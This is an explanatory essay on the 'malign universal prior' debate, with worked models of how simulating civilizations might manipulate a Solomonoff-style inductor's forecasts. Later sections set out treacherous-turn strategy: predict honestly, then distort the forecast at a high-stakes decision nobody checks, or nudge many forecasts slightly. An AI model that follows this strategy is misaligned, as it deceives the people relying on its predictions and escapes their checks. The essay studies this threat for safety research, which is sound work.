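The manipulators' goals are as evenly opposed as before, but the forecast has fallen by 0.24. Those who want a high forecast can raise their own prediction only from 0.9 to 1, while those who want a low one can reduce theirs from 0.9 to 0. The gross push is still 0.30, but the net push is now four-fifths of that.

More generally, if manipulators with a combined weight m split evenly between forecasts of 1 and 0, and everyone else forecasts h, the combined forecast is (1 − m)h + m/2. The manipulators pull every forecast towards 0.5, just as a coin-flipping program with their weight would. To leave a forecast of 0.9 unchanged, the manipulators forecasting 1 would need nine times the weight of those forecasting 0, and symmetric preferences give no reason to expect that ratio.

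The effect can be large enough to decide a question even when the manipulators have little weight. In the rocket example, the engineers cancel the launch if the forecast is above 1%. Suppose the intended program still has 98% of the weight and puts the chance of an explosion at 0.1%, but two groups of manipulators now have 1% each. One group predicts an explosion with certainty, and the other predicts with certainty that there will be none. The forecast is about 1.1%, so the engineers cancel the launch. Giving more weight to the group that predicts no explosion would not change this, because as long as 1% of the weight predicts an explosion with certainty, the forecast cannot fall below 1%.

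## How many manipulators would join, and what each would gain

A civilization that expects many rivals might decide not to try to manipulate the universal prior, since it would have little influence and the attempt would take resources it could use at home. If most civilizations reasoned this way, the prior could be almost free of manipulation even where opposing influences would not cancel out. Christiano thinks this reasoning undermines itself, because each participant stands to gain more when fewer civilizations take part.

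### The "measly influence" objection

In a 2018 forum exchange, a critic argued to Christiano that influencing an inductor might gain a civilization too little to justify the computation. The critic said the civilization would have to simulate all kinds of possible universes to find out which ones it cares about and where people in them use the universal prior for momentous decisions. It might also have to simulate its own universe to work out which output channels to aim for. In return, it would get only "a pretty measly influence over our beliefs", because many civilizations with opposing values, in universes about equally simple, would be doing the same. It might prefer to spend the computation on something it values directly, such as simulating happy copies of its own members.

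Christiano replied that if the universal prior is benign, few manipulators are competing for it, so anyone who tries will get a lot of influence. If it is malign, he said, the critic has already conceded the point. He agreed that returns fall as more civilizations join, which limits how much manipulation there can be. But he thought civilizations would keep joining until manipulators held a large majority of the probability, and the critic accepted this.

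They also disagreed about how many resources manipulation would take. Christiano thought the computations would not take very many in total, since a civilization can run them once and send the results through many output channels. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu similarly calls the resources needed "relatively fixed" and suggests that influence over many other universes could justify using them, although dilution keeps the benefit from growing in proportion to the number of universes.

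Both men saw a difficulty if good predictions depend on precise historical detail, because the simulations would then need much more computation. Christiano thought this might keep the prior benign for an ideal inductor conditioned on real data, since cruder simulations would get the data wrong and be ruled out. It would not protect people who only reason about the prior, because they can't check a simulation's historical accuracy any better than the simulators can. It also wouldn't matter if most universes were too small to run such simulations, as long as some very large ones had inhabitants who cared about small ones.

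### A model of free entry

Neither side of the exchange wrote down a model. The one below is an illustration with invented numbers, but it shows when Christiano's answer works.

Suppose the intended program has weight B and each manipulator that joins adds weight m, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Full control of the inductor's decision is worth V to any manipulator, an attempt costs c, and each manipulator's gain is proportional to its share of the total weight. If n manipulators join, each gains

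V × m / (B + nm)

More will join as long as this is greater than c. They stop when B + nm = Vm/c, and at that point

manipulators' combined share = nm / (B + nm) = 1 − Bc/(Vm)

The number of manipulators that have joined is then V/c − B/m. The table gives the results when full control is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt.

| Weight of each manipulator | Gain to a lone manipulator | Number that join | Manipulators' combined share |
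|---|---|---|---|
| B | 500c | 999 | 99.9% |
| B/10 | 91c | 990 | 99% |
| B/100 | 9.9c | 900 | 90% |
| B/500 | 2.0c | 500 | 50% |
| B/1,000 | just under c | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, the critic and Christiano are both right. Each manipulator gets only a thousandth of the weight, just enough to cover its costs, but together they get almost all of it. Their total costs are 999c, equal to their total winnings.

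In the last row, nobody joins. A lone manipulator would have no rivals, but the intended program would outweigh the manipulator's a thousand to one, so the manipulator would gain slightly less than it spent. Here the prior is benign, yet nobody could get much influence over it. Christiano's inference that a benign prior offers a large prize therefore fails if harmless programs hold enough of the weight. Making each manipulator's program about 10 bits longer than in the first row is enough to cut the manipulators' combined share from 99.9% to zero.

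### What Christiano's answer assumes

In this model, manipulators get most of the weight only if Vm is more than twice Bc, and 90% of it only if Vm is ten times Bc. For either to happen, a lone manipulator must, roughly, expect to gain several times what it spends. B must also include every harmless program that predicts the data, not just the intended one.

The model also assumes that there are always more civilizations ready to join. A large prize can give a civilization a reason to act, but it doesn't shorten that civilization's program. If all the potential manipulators together have weight T, their share can't exceed T/(B + T), however much the decision is worth.

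Cohen estimated the manipulators' route at 96 bits and the harmless direct program, which contains no planning civilization, at about 30. Twenty of the 96 bits are for the chance that the inhabitants decide to send such predictions and later decide to turn treacherous. The model treats joining as a choice that depends on the prize, so those 20 bits should be subtracted, leaving 76. Even if every potential manipulator joined, the direct program would still have an advantage of about 46 bits, outweighing them by about 70 trillion to one.

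Christiano's arbitrary example, by contrast, gives a 400-bit advantage to channels that a civilization can control. If nothing offset that advantage, a single manipulator would take nearly all the weight, and later arrivals would only split that weight with it. Christiano was relying on his earlier argument that manipulators start with a high weight, as he acknowledged in his reply to the critic. Free entry supports the narrower claim that rivalry by itself will not keep the manipulators' combined share low.

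The number of civilizations that could join is uncertain. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth lists several conditions a universe would have to meet. Among other things, intelligent life would probably have to evolve fairly early, because a program needs extra bits to point to a very late time. That life would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and it would need a lot of computing power. Christiano pointed out that an obstacle that stops 90% of universes makes little difference unless there are many such obstacles. Each one amounts to a penalty of 3.3 bits, so six independent ones would add up to about 20 bits and leave one universe in a million.

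#### Joining with a small probability

A civilization can choose something between a full attempt and none. Christiano gave the example of a civilization that acts with a probability of 1%. Cohen objected that people with goals don't behave like that, since someone who puts 1% of their values on an aim does not act at random, one time in a hundred, as if they valued nothing else. Christiano answered that randomizing is only one of the options, so a civilization that chose its best option would do at least as well.

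In the free-entry model, acting with 1% probability divides both the weight and the expected cost by a hundred, so a civilization in the last row of the table would still lose by joining. Randomizing helps a civilization that has far more weight than it needs. One that outweighed the harmless programs a thousand to one could act with 1% probability and still outweigh them ten to one.

Randomizing also helps when identical civilizations face the same choice. Suppose there are ten thousand of them, each with weight B. Only 999 can join without making a loss, but if they all reason the same way, they will all reach the same answer. They can get close to that number if each joins with about 10% probability.

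The civilization in Christiano's story never gets feedback about whether its efforts work, so its decision depends entirely on its estimate of what others will do. In an ordinary market, by contrast, firms learn from their losses that too many of them have entered. If every civilization wrongly believed that ten thousand others had joined, none would join, and nothing would correct the mistake. Christiano allowed for this in his reply to the critic by describing the limit as applying to how much people believe the prior is being manipulated.

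#### Joining to keep rivals out

The model may also underestimate the incentive to join, because it assigns the same value to influence taken from the inductor's owners as to influence taken from rivals. Suppose a civilization values its own control at 100, the owners' choice at 0, and a typical rival's choice at −100. Taking 1% of the influence from the owners is then worth 1 to the civilization, while taking it from rivals is worth 2. A civilization that would otherwise have left the inductor alone could therefore join because it expects hostile rivals.

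### Which manipulators get crowded out

If all manipulators had equal weights, each would break even, but a civilization with a shorter program gets more influence for the same resources. As competition grows, the civilizations with the longest programs should therefore give up first.

The earlier example, in which the number of manipulators grows by a factor of 1.87 with each extra bit of program length, shows how this affects cancellation. Suppose again that full control is worth 1,000 times the resources an attempt takes, and that harmless programs have negligible weight. Joining is then worthwhile only for manipulators whose programs are at most seven bits longer than the shortest. About 170 join, with 43% of the weight the manipulators would have had if all had joined. The one with the shortest program gains about 157 times what it spends, while those with the longest programs barely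 break even.

In this example, crowding out raises the simplest manipulator's share of the manipulators' weight from 6.7% to 16%. If the manipulators' aims are random, their pushes also cancel less completely, and the typical net push rises from 9% of the gross push to about 22%, because most of the small manipulators that would have balanced the large ones are gone.

It also leaves most manipulators with a profit. The 170 manipulators spend 17% of what the decision is worth, whereas equal manipulators would have kept joining until they had spent nearly all of it. Even so, the marginal manipulator's influence is as small as the critic said.

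### When influence follows spending

So far, each attempt has required a fixed amount of resources and had a fixed weight. In some competitions, a rival can instead increase its share by spending more resources. In one simple version, which economists call a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock, each rival's share of the prize equals its share of the total resources spent.

If one rival spends x and the others spend S between them, it ends up with

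V × x/(x + S) − x

A manipulator that spends x on a prize worth V, while its rivals spend S in total, gains from spending more as long as VS/(x + S)² is greater than 1. If n equal manipulators all increase their spending until this expression equals 1, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. That total is half the prize's value for two manipulators, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. With ten, each spends 9% of the prize's value to win 10% of it. They would all be better off if they all spent less, but any one that cut back alone would lose more than it saved.

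This fits a danger that AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor calls "simulation warfare" in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. It concerns naturalized inductors, which model themselves as part of the world and estimate where in it they might be. Alien civilizations guess what data humans will give such an inductor. They then build many inductors of their own and feed them the same data, followed by the message they want the humans' inductor to predict. If the aliens guess well, most of the inductors in the universe that have seen this data are theirs, so an inductor that reasons about which one it might be will expect the aliens' message.

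The aliens could use real planets, kept like zoos, instead of simulations. Hidden nanobots would influence what a person on each planet writes. In either case, a civilization that builds twice as many copies roughly doubles its share of the influence, so its share depends on how many resources it is willing to use.

Rivalry can make this kind of inductor less accurate. Suppose the decision is worth the resources needed to run a million simulations, and the real inductor counts the same as one simulation. A lone manipulator would stop at 999 simulations, which give it 99.9% of the probability, because another would use more resources than the added probability was worth. Ten equal rivals would run about 900,000 in total, reducing the real inductor's share from one in a thousand to about one in 900,000. They would run most of these simulations to take probability from each other.

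Taylor considers giving more weight to inductors whose decisions affect more of the universe. If a natural Earth counted a billion times as much as a zoo, the aliens would need a billion zoos to match it. But the designers would have to know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If they got this wrong, the aliens could give their zoos access to a region that the measure of importance overvalued. Taylor is pessimistic about finding a good enough measure before having an inductor to help. With a bad one, rivals would compete to look important rather than to build copies.

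### Why copies add less weight in the universal prior

The universal prior gives weight to programs, regardless of how many simulations they contain. If a universe runs a trillion simulations, a program that reads from one of them needs at least 40 bits on average to specify which one. The combined weight of all the programs that read from the simulations can't be more than the weight of the universe. Wyeth made a similar point to a commenter, saying that a civilization that runs a trillion simulations of someone certainly does not get a trillion times the weight it would get from running one.

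This is compatible with Wei Dai's estimate that each of a trillion simulations has roughly the weight of the real planet, because the real planet is hard to locate too. If the planet and each simulation all take 60 bits to locate, in universes that are equally simple, the simulations together outweigh the planet by a trillion to one. Christiano likewise thought that, for many kinds of output rule, writing the data in more places would proportionally increase the chance that the rule reads it.

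Copies matter much less in competition between manipulators, who can use better channels. Suppose a civilization controls a channel that takes 10 bits to specify. A trillion copies that take 60 bits each would add only about 0.1% to the civilization's weight. A rival in another universe could overtake it with a trillion such copies only if the rival's universe were much simpler.

A civilization can control more channels by using more resources, but with steeply falling returns. Xu suggests that because weight falls exponentially with complexity, a civilization might get most of its possible influence from very small regions of space. Suppose, for example, that its channels have a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of its total weight, and that each takes the same resources to control. If controlling all of them would be worth 1,000 times the resources needed for one, only the nine with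 the most weight are worth controlling. If rivals reduce that value to 10 times, only three are. Rivals therefore lead a civilization to use fewer resources, whereas in simulation warfare their arrival increases the total resources that the rivals use as a group.

The Tullock contest is a better model for factions that share a universe, since they can spend resources fighting over the same short channel. Christiano thinks such rivals would be reasonably likely to bargain early to avoid this waste. For factions in different universes, extra spending usually adds much less weight, so the free-entry model is closer to the competition the critic described.

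### Whether the prize disappears

All these calculations assume that someone uses the universal prior for important decisions. Xu raises the possibility that nobody will. If humans conclude that the prior is malign and refuse to rely on it, their reasoning is evidence that civilizations elsewhere will do the same. There would then be no decisions to influence, so no civilization would spend resources trying.

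Xu replies that the symmetry breaks if some civilizations do not realize the danger or cannot coordinate to avoid it. He gives the example of a universe with enormous computing power, where someone might be able to base decisions on a close approximation to the universal prior soon after discovering it, before anyone had worked out the risk. The outcome in which everyone abstains is also unstable, because a prior that nobody manipulates would be worth using again.

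If only some inductors stop using the prior, those who keep using it may benefit little. For example, the prize in the first row of the free-entry table might come from a thousand equally valuable inductors, with each manipulator spreading its weight evenly over them. If nine hundred inductors stop using the prior, the total prize falls from 1,000c to 100c. But manipulators who foresee which ones will stop can put ten times as much weight on each remaining inductor. The number of manipulators that join falls from 999 to about 100, and their combined share of each remaining inductor's probability stays at about 99.9%. If they cannot tell which inductors will stop and so spread their weight over all thousand, their share falls only to 99%.

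## Choosing which inductors to target

A program that prints one string can match the data of only one inductor, although two inductors whose data begin identically can share a program until their data diverge. A civilization that wants to influence many inductors therefore has to divide its weight among them, either by sending different data through different output channels or by choosing at random which data to send.

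One commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* thought that the inhabitants of a simple universe could have no useful strategy, because many inductors may be running that universe and each would need a different message. The inhabitants would be causing mischief blindly. Xu answered that they could pick an inductor at random, because a one in a hundred chance of getting some resources is better than no chance.

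How widely a civilization should spread its weight depends on how strong it is. Suppose that harmless programs have a weight of B on each inductor's data, that the civilization has 1,000B in total, and that its influence over each inductor is proportional to its share of the probability.

| Number of targets | Manipulator's weight on each | Share of each inductor | Total influence, in whole inductors |
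|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100B | 99% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | B | 50% | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | B/1,000 | 0.1% | 999 |

Spreading weight over more inductors always adds influence here, because extra weight on an inductor the manipulator already dominates achieves little. But the manipulator has to find and simulate each target, and a tiny share of an inductor's probability may not change any of its decisions. If changing them takes half of the probability, the manipulator can control at most 1,000 inductors. If 1% is enough, as it roughly was in the rocket example, it can control up to 99,000.

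### The seven-bit argument

Christiano calculated the penalty for having many targets from the number of targets alone. Cohen preferred to start with the bits needed to specify a particular camera on Earth and subtract the bits saved by the anthropic update. Christiano found it awkward to express a small number as the difference between two very large ones, but Cohen's version makes it easier to see what happens when manipulators become more selective.

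Suppose manipulators shorten their list of targets enough to save 7 bits. They now aim at only about one in 128 of the inductors they might have chosen, so each target gets 128 times as much weight, but there is about a 99% chance that our inductor isn't on the list. If manipulators in different worlds draw up different lists, about 1% of them will choose us, and we have to worry again. However, those manipulators have only about 1% of the total weight, which cancels the 7-bit saving.

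For example, suppose there are 1,280 equally attractive inductors and 128 manipulators with a weight of m each. If every manipulator targets every inductor, each inductor faces a weight of m/1,280 from each manipulator, for a total of m/10. If each manipulator instead picks ten inductors at random, it can put a weight of m/10 on each. On average, one manipulator then targets each inductor, so the average total weight is still m/10.

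Selective targeting leaves the average weight unchanged but makes the competition very different. With random lists, about 37% of the inductors have no manipulator, another 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. A manipulator that has an inductor to itself can capture it, because nothing offsets its push. When all 128 manipulators target the same inductor and push in random directions, the typical net push is 9% of the gross push.

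Cohen applied the same reasoning to civilizations in worlds like ours. They could use what they know about their own world to guess more accurately which inductors matter, but he thought the bits this saved would equal the extra bits needed to specify that they live in such a world.

### Sampling important predictions

Christiano replied that manipulators can sample their targets from the distribution of important predictions instead of settling on a short list. They would choose each target as often as it would come up if someone drew strings from the universal prior and kept only those that important decisions depend on.

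A harmless program could sample from the same distribution. Let a be the total weight of the programs whose output manipulators control, and d the weight of the harmless program. If q(x) is the probability of drawing the data x, then for the inductor with that data

manipulators' weight / harmless program's weight = a q(x) / (d q(x)) = a/d

The ratio is the same for every inductor, regardless of how many there are or how hard any of them is to locate. If the manipulators have a ten-bit advantage over this program, they outweigh it a thousand to one on every important prediction, and a ten-bit disadvantage reverses the ratio. Christiano concluded that manipulators would control either every important prediction or at most a tiny fraction of them, unless the two sides were extremely close.

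Manipulators at a disadvantage can still win a few predictions by ignoring the rest. If they are 7 bits behind the harmless program, they could concentrate on one in 1,280 of the important predictions and outweigh it ten to one on those. If they are 50 bits behind, they would have to ignore all but about one in a quadrillion just to match it.

### A harmless program that makes the same update

The harmless program in this comparison is Cohen's direct program. It searches possible universes for important strings and prints one with probability proportional to its weight in the universal prior. The universes it searches contain civilizations, but those civilizations don't choose what the program prints.

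Whether this program also beats the intended program depends on how rare important strings are. If they hold a fraction 2^(−s) of the universal prior, ignoring all other strings multiplies the probability of each important one by 2^s. A route that needs k bits to make this update therefore beats the intended program if s is greater than k. Cohen guessed that k is about 30 for the direct program and 96 for the manipulators. If important strings held one part in a quadrillion of the prior, s would be about 50, which would put the direct program 20 bits ahead of the intended program and the manipulators 46 bits behind it.

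Xu's guesses about the anthropic update add up to 30 to 40 bits, but they start from universes and decisions that already use the prior. Most strings are not anyone's data, so s could be much larger. A larger s would help the direct program and the manipulators equally, so the gap between them would still be 66 bits on Cohen's figures.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that nothing inside a program can simulate exact use of the prior. This objection also applies to the direct program, so either route would require finding people who use some approximation.

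The table breaks down Cohen's estimates and gives Christiano's answers.

| Step | Cohen's best guess (bits) | Cohen's range | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning civilizations emerge | 18 | 10–50 | Replace the first three steps with one search for a pattern that such civilizations could make |
| The program has not yet begun to print | 18 | 10–30 | The same search replaces this step |
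| The inhabitants guess a channel they can control | 40 | 18–150 | The same search replaces this step |
| They decide to send important predictions | 15 | 8–35 | A search for deliberate signals largely skips this step |
| They decide to turn | 5 | 1–12 | Combine this with the previous step, as a single wish to influence predictors |
| **Manipulators' total** | **96** | **47–277** | |
| **Direct program** | **30** | **18–100** | A civilization could exploit a simpler search of the same kind |

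These ranges are guesses. Cohen gave each one a 50% chance of containing the estimate he would reach if he thought about it alone for an hour and wrote up his reasoning. He left out the bits needed to get past trivial outputs, such as an endless string of zeros, because both routes need them.

The range for each total is the sum of the low ends and the sum of the high ends. Cohen said that the ranges were fairly correlated, so if one step is easier or harder than he thought, the others probably are too. The direct program leads by 29 bits if every estimate is at its low end, and by 177 if every estimate is at its high end. The manipulators win only if their own steps are easy and the direct program is hard to write, for example if they need 47 bits and it needs 100.

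Christiano disputed Cohen's comparison more than the individual numbers. In that comparison, the direct program can search for what it needs, but the manipulators have to arise in a universe that happens to have a suitable channel. Christiano wanted to compare the direct program with a search for signals that a civilization could engineer, such as the most frequent sequence or whatever is strangest by some measure, and he expected the search for signals to be simpler.

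He also pointed out that the last two steps together imply that only one civilization in a million tries to influence the prior. He found that surprisingly low, though not indefensible, since it depends on what a civilization must give up to try. Cohen explained that his 5 bits for turning meant 31 of every 32 civilizations trying to control their world's output would be doing it to keep their own world running.

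Cohen accepted that searching for signals would save many bits, and he lowered his guess for the channel from 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60. But he thought the search would need extra instructions. If a civilization built many beacons, the program would have to combine their messages or decide which beacon took precedence. It would also have to translate a physical structure into bits. Cohen also noted that a narrower category can be easier to specify than a broader one. Prime numbers, for example, are easier to specify than numbers with fewer than six factors. Important predictions might therefore be simple to search for even if they are rare. His very preliminary guess was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

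That guess removes most of his original 66-bit gap. Suppose the search for signals takes 15 to 45 bits, which is within 15 bits of his 30-bit estimate for the direct program, and that it skips the decision to send important predictions. Adding 5 bits for turning gives the manipulators a total of 20 to 50 bits. They would then be somewhere between 10 bits ahead of the direct program, outweighing it about a thousand to one, and 20 bits behind, outweighed about a million to one.

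The direct program might also be easier to fool than Cohen's comparison suggests. If it used a crude definition of "important decision", a civilization could stage scenes that fit the definition and have the program print whatever happened in them.

Competition among manipulators affects the forecast only if together they hold a substantial share of the probability. With Cohen's original figures, they would hold about one part in 70 quintillion, so the forecast would barely change whether they cancelled out or one of them won. With a 10-bit lead over the harmless programs, they would hold 99.9%, and the forecast would depend almost entirely on the outcome of their competition.

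### How reference machines divide the field

A civilization gains most by targeting inductors whose reference machine gives the civilization's universe a short description. In an illustrative story by Christiano, a civilization discovers that a Turing machine with 22 states can describe its physics. It estimates that perhaps one civilization in a million defines its prior using something equivalent to Turing machines. By concentrating on those civilizations, it could save about 20 bits.

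A language favours a universe only if it shortens that universe's program compared with other programs. If a language added 50 bits to every program, their relative weights would not change.

For example, suppose there are a thousand civilizations in universes with different laws, and each has a favourable language in which its program is 20 bits shorter than those of the other 999. Averaged over all thousand languages, the civilizations are equally strong. If equally strong civilizations pushed in random directions, their net push would typically be about 3% of the gross push. But in any one language, the favoured civilization outweighs the other 999 combined by about a thousand to one. Each inductor therefore has only one serious manipulator, whose push is almost unopposed.

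The favoured civilization dominates even if all thousand civilizations target every inductor. If each civilization instead concentrates on inductors that use the language that favours it, it no longer divides its weight among a thousand languages, and it gains another 10 bits against the harmless programs.

Neth's result that different versions of the prior converge in their predictions does not remove this advantage. Two civilizations that have both predicted perfectly keep whatever ratio of weights the language gave them.

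Languages do much less to separate civilizations whose universes share the same laws. For example, if many starting patterns in the Game of Life lead to civilizations, a language with a short description of the Game of Life favours all of them. They would all have reason to target people who use that language, and their opposing aims could still largely cancel out.

The choice of language affects the direct program too, because finding inductors that use a particular version of the prior requires a description of that prior's reference machine. Christiano thought that describing a language within itself usually takes far more bits than describing a simple universe that produces life. The civilization avoids these extra bits because it can study its own physics, notice which languages make that physics simple to describe, and target the people who use them. Cohen replied that an awkward language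 should make both descriptions longer. He thought simple computations would arise in simple worlds at least as readily as life does.

Another critic argued that the civilization's advantage would cancel out. The civilization's universe is simple in the inductor's language, so it might care most about other universes that are simple in that language, and the inductor's universe might not be. Christiano answered that the direct program also has to describe the inductor's universe in that language, so the same penalty applies to both. The critic agreed, and concluded that the civilization's saving over the direct program is the length of the language's description of itself. Nobody in the exchange estimated that length, so it is hard to say whether the direct program, at Cohen's figure of 30 bits, is long enough to allow that saving.

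### Randomizing the reference machine

Xu considers a defence that would deny manipulators the advantage of knowing the reference machine. People could use very precise historical data to choose the machine. A civilization would then have to simulate that history in great detail to learn whether the machine favoured it. If it couldn't predict the machine, it couldn't pick out the inductors that favoured it, and one might hope that no civilization would care about the decision.

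A randomly chosen machine will still favour some universes by giving them short descriptions. If civilizations in those universes have been sending the inductor's data anyway, the machine will give them extra weight. Randomizing therefore works as a defence only if it discourages civilizations from trying.

In the free-entry model, whether civilizations join depends on the value of the decision. Suppose there are a million equally likely machines, each favouring a different civilization, and a civilization gets full control if its machine is the one used and nothing otherwise. If control is worth 1,000 times the resources an attempt takes, the expected gain is a thousandth of those resources, so nobody joins. If control is worth a billion times those resources, the expected gain is 1,000 times what an attempt takes, so every civilization joins.

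A civilization can also target many inductors at once. If it targets a billion that have each chosen a machine at random, about a thousand will use one that favours it, though it won't know which. But it has to divide its weight among a billion inductors instead of a thousand, which reduces the weight on each by about 20 bits. If only one machine in a billion were favourable, the reduction would be about 30 bits. Randomizing is most useful when the manipulators' lead over harmless programs is smaller than this reduction. It is unnecessary on Cohen's original estimates, and it would make little difference to the 400-bit lead in Christiano's arbitrary example.

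Xu notes that the defence relies on two assumptions. The first is that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. A manipulator also has to reproduce the inductor's data exactly to keep any weight, so it must be able to reconstruct some of the inductor's history. If the details that determine the machine are in the data or follow from them, the manipulator can work out the machine without much further effort. The defence therefore works only if those details are harder to reconstruct than the data.

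The second assumption is that civilizations favoured by different machines cannot coordinate, since together they could be ready for any machine that came up.

### Whether small worlds can cover their targets

Veedrac, a commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, objects that the argument has small worlds trying to manipulate a far larger number of other worlds. If the agents in a small world need information pointing them to a particular target, that information must be in a form they can interpret, which limits how compactly it can be encoded. If they instead simulate as many worlds as possible and interfere with all of them, they "run out of room". Veedrac expects the simplest program to find the target with a more powerful search procedure that is not a rational agent. Cohen's direct program is one such procedure.

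To illustrate the counting argument with invented numbers, suppose that intended programs are 1,000 bits long and that the manipulators' universes and channels take 100 bits to specify. There are then at most 2^1000 intended programs, each with its own string of data, and at most 2^100 manipulators' programs. If each of the manipulators' programs printed only one string, together they could match no more than one target in 2^900.

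A small program can run a vast universe for a very long time, so the manipulators need not run out of physical room to send many strings, but their weight in the prior is limited. If they divided it evenly among all 2^1000 targets, selecting each target would take another 1,000 bits. The manipulators' route would then need 1,100 bits, and the intended program would outweigh it by a factor of 2^100.

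To match the total of 1,000 bits, the manipulators would have to ignore all but one in 2^100 of the possible targets, so that selecting one took only 900 bits. Veedrac is right that small worlds cannot effectively manipulate every other world, but their manipulators need to target only the inductors whose decisions are worth influencing. The reviewer who asked how many pigeons and holes there were cited Veedrac's comment as a reason to doubt Xu's argument. In this example, whether the manipulators have the advantage depends on whether inductors worth influencing are rarer than one in 2^100, and neither Veedrac nor Xu estimates that fraction.

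## When rivals predict honestly and when they turn

Once several manipulators have matched an inductor's data, each has to choose between predicting accurately and turning, which means distorting a prediction for its own ends. If the inductor later observes the outcome, a manipulator that made a false prediction loses weight. When the inductor rescales, the weight of every program that predicted correctly grows by the same factor, so the manipulator's rivals gain along with the intended program. Each manipulator therefore has a reason to let the others turn first.

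### The loss bound

Forecasters often measure errors by log loss. An inductor that gave a probability of q to what then happened loses log₂(1/q) bits, so it loses 1 bit if q was 50%, 6.6 bits if q was 1%, and nothing if q was 100%. The losses from successive predictions add up to the loss on the whole record, because the probabilities multiply.

Let w be the intended program's starting weight, I(x) the probability it gives to a record x, and M(x) the probability the inductor gives to the same record. M(x) is a sum of contributions from all the programs, and none of them is negative, so

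M(x) ≥ w × I(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log₂(1/M(x)) − log₂(1/I(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w)

The left-hand side is the amount by which the inductor's total loss exceeds the intended program's. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses the same inequality in its proofs, and notes that error bounds for Bayesian prediction usually grow with the logarithm of 1/w.

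The number of manipulators does not appear in the bound, so for the same w, the limit on excess loss is the same for ten thousand of them as for one. If their presence lowers w, the intended program's starting weight, each halving raises the limit by only one bit. For an intended program of 1,000 bits, the limit is 1,000 bits. If that program always predicts correctly and with certainty, the inductor can give the correct outcome a probability of 1% or less at most 150 times, however long it runs.

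The intended program's share after the data is w × I(x)/M(x), so the excess loss is exactly the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that share has grown. Each bit that the inductor loses relative to the intended program doubles the program's share.

But the bound applies to prediction error measured in bits, regardless of the consequences. A false forecast about tomorrow's rainfall adds as many bits of error as a false forecast about a war if the inductor was equally confident in both.

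### Why it pays to turn last

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the intended program has a weight of 0.001 and three manipulators have 0.333 each. The intended program is always right. Each manipulator turns once, by making a confident false forecast that the inductor then checks.

| Who turns | Their share at the time | Probability the inductor gives the truth | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
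| All three together | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.97 |
| The first, alone | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.58 |
| The second, alone | 49.9% | 50.1% | 1.00 |
| The third, alone | 99.7% | 0.3% | 8.38 |

The three manipulators cause the inductor the same total loss whether they turn separately or together, because in both cases the intended program's share grows from 0.001 to 1. When they turn separately, the first to turn controls a third of the forecast and the last controls nearly all of it, although they started with equal weights.

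How long a manipulator should wait before turning depends on what its rivals do and how much later decisions are worth. Suppose a turn is worth the manipulator's share multiplied by the value of the decision. If one of its two rivals is about to turn, the manipulator should wait if the next opportunity is worth more than two-thirds of the present one. If both are about to turn, it should wait if the next opportunity is worth more than a third of the present one. If neither is, waiting doesn't increase its share, so it should turn now unless a better opportunity lies ahead.

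Since all three can reason this way, they may all predict accurately until they reach the most valuable decision they expect to see. They would then turn at the same moment, when none of them has lost any weight and their opposing influences are most likely to cancel. On a question where the intended program forecasts 0.5, two manipulators that want a high forecast and one that wants a low one would together produce a forecast of 0.67. If they turned one at a time instead, the last survivor could produce a forecast above 0.99. Waiting makes the manipulators harder to detect but leaves each of them with more opposition, unless they can agree to turn together in the same direction.

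### When waiting stops paying

One urgent decision can remove a manipulator's reason to wait. If the inductor's owners are about to choose a program that will run their economy from then on, a manipulator that saves its weight for later may have no later decisions to influence. A manipulator might also turn early if it fears that a rival's conspicuous failure will make the owners abandon the inductor.

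A manipulator also has no reason to wait if nobody will check its prediction, as with the cancelled rocket launch, because its rivals then gain nothing when it turns. It could even turn repeatedly, predicting disaster from the same option every time the owners considered it, as long as they kept avoiding that option.

Wyeth also argues, in the comments on his 2025 post, that an inductor that expects simulators to reward it will learn something when the reward doesn't arrive. Threats may stay credible for longer, because a simulator only has to carry out a threat if the inductor disobeys. Another commenter replied that the inductor can also discover a broken promise too late, because the promise might require its side to do something irreversible first, such as building a copy of the other agent or handing over all power to it.

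A manipulator can also turn by slightly distorting many forecasts instead of telling a single confident lie. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50% and a manipulator forecasts 60%. On average, it loses about 0.03 bits per prediction relative to the intended program, so its weight relative to the intended program's would typically halve after about 34 such forecasts. A manipulator with nearly all the weight would move the inductor's forecast by almost ten percentage points each time.

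### Whether enough data removes manipulators

In a comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that enough data removes the problem. He reasoned from the prior's long-run guarantee that the owners need only feed the inductor enough data before asking it for any output, although nobody can calculate how much that is.

The loss bound supports part of this argument, because it limits the total distortion that the data can expose. But extra data does nothing against manipulators that are still predicting honestly while they wait to distort later predictions. In the three-manipulator example, a trillion observations that all four programs predict correctly would leave the intended program with 0.1%. The amount of data matters less than whether it includes predictions that a manipulator wants to distort.

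Wentworth himself notes that the guarantee covers only computable worlds. An exact inductor is not computable, so the guarantee does not cover a world that reacts to the inductor's output. Someone could, for example, copy the inductor, work out what the original will predict, and arrange for the opposite to happen. Wentworth concludes that malign behaviour depends on the inductor's surroundings, not on the prior alone. He expects the problem to disappear once researchers have a good theory of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about.

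Christiano replied that manipulators could confine their distortions to important decisions without feedback. He agreed that the problem would not matter if the owners got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. But he didn't see how a better theory of embedded reasoners would help. Someone who estimates features of the prior by mathematical reasoning seems similarly vulnerable, even in a computable universe.

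Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but interpreted it more broadly. He thought the owners need to know the correct decision in any class of cases that a manipulator could recognize, so that they can include such cases in the training data. He considered it less important whether they find out before or after acting, so he did not see catastrophes as central. Christiano answered that the owners must also find the cases on which manipulators would turn, either by searching for them in advance or by learning from failures as they happen. If they cannot find these cases in advance and a failure would be catastrophic, the first failure can be fatal.

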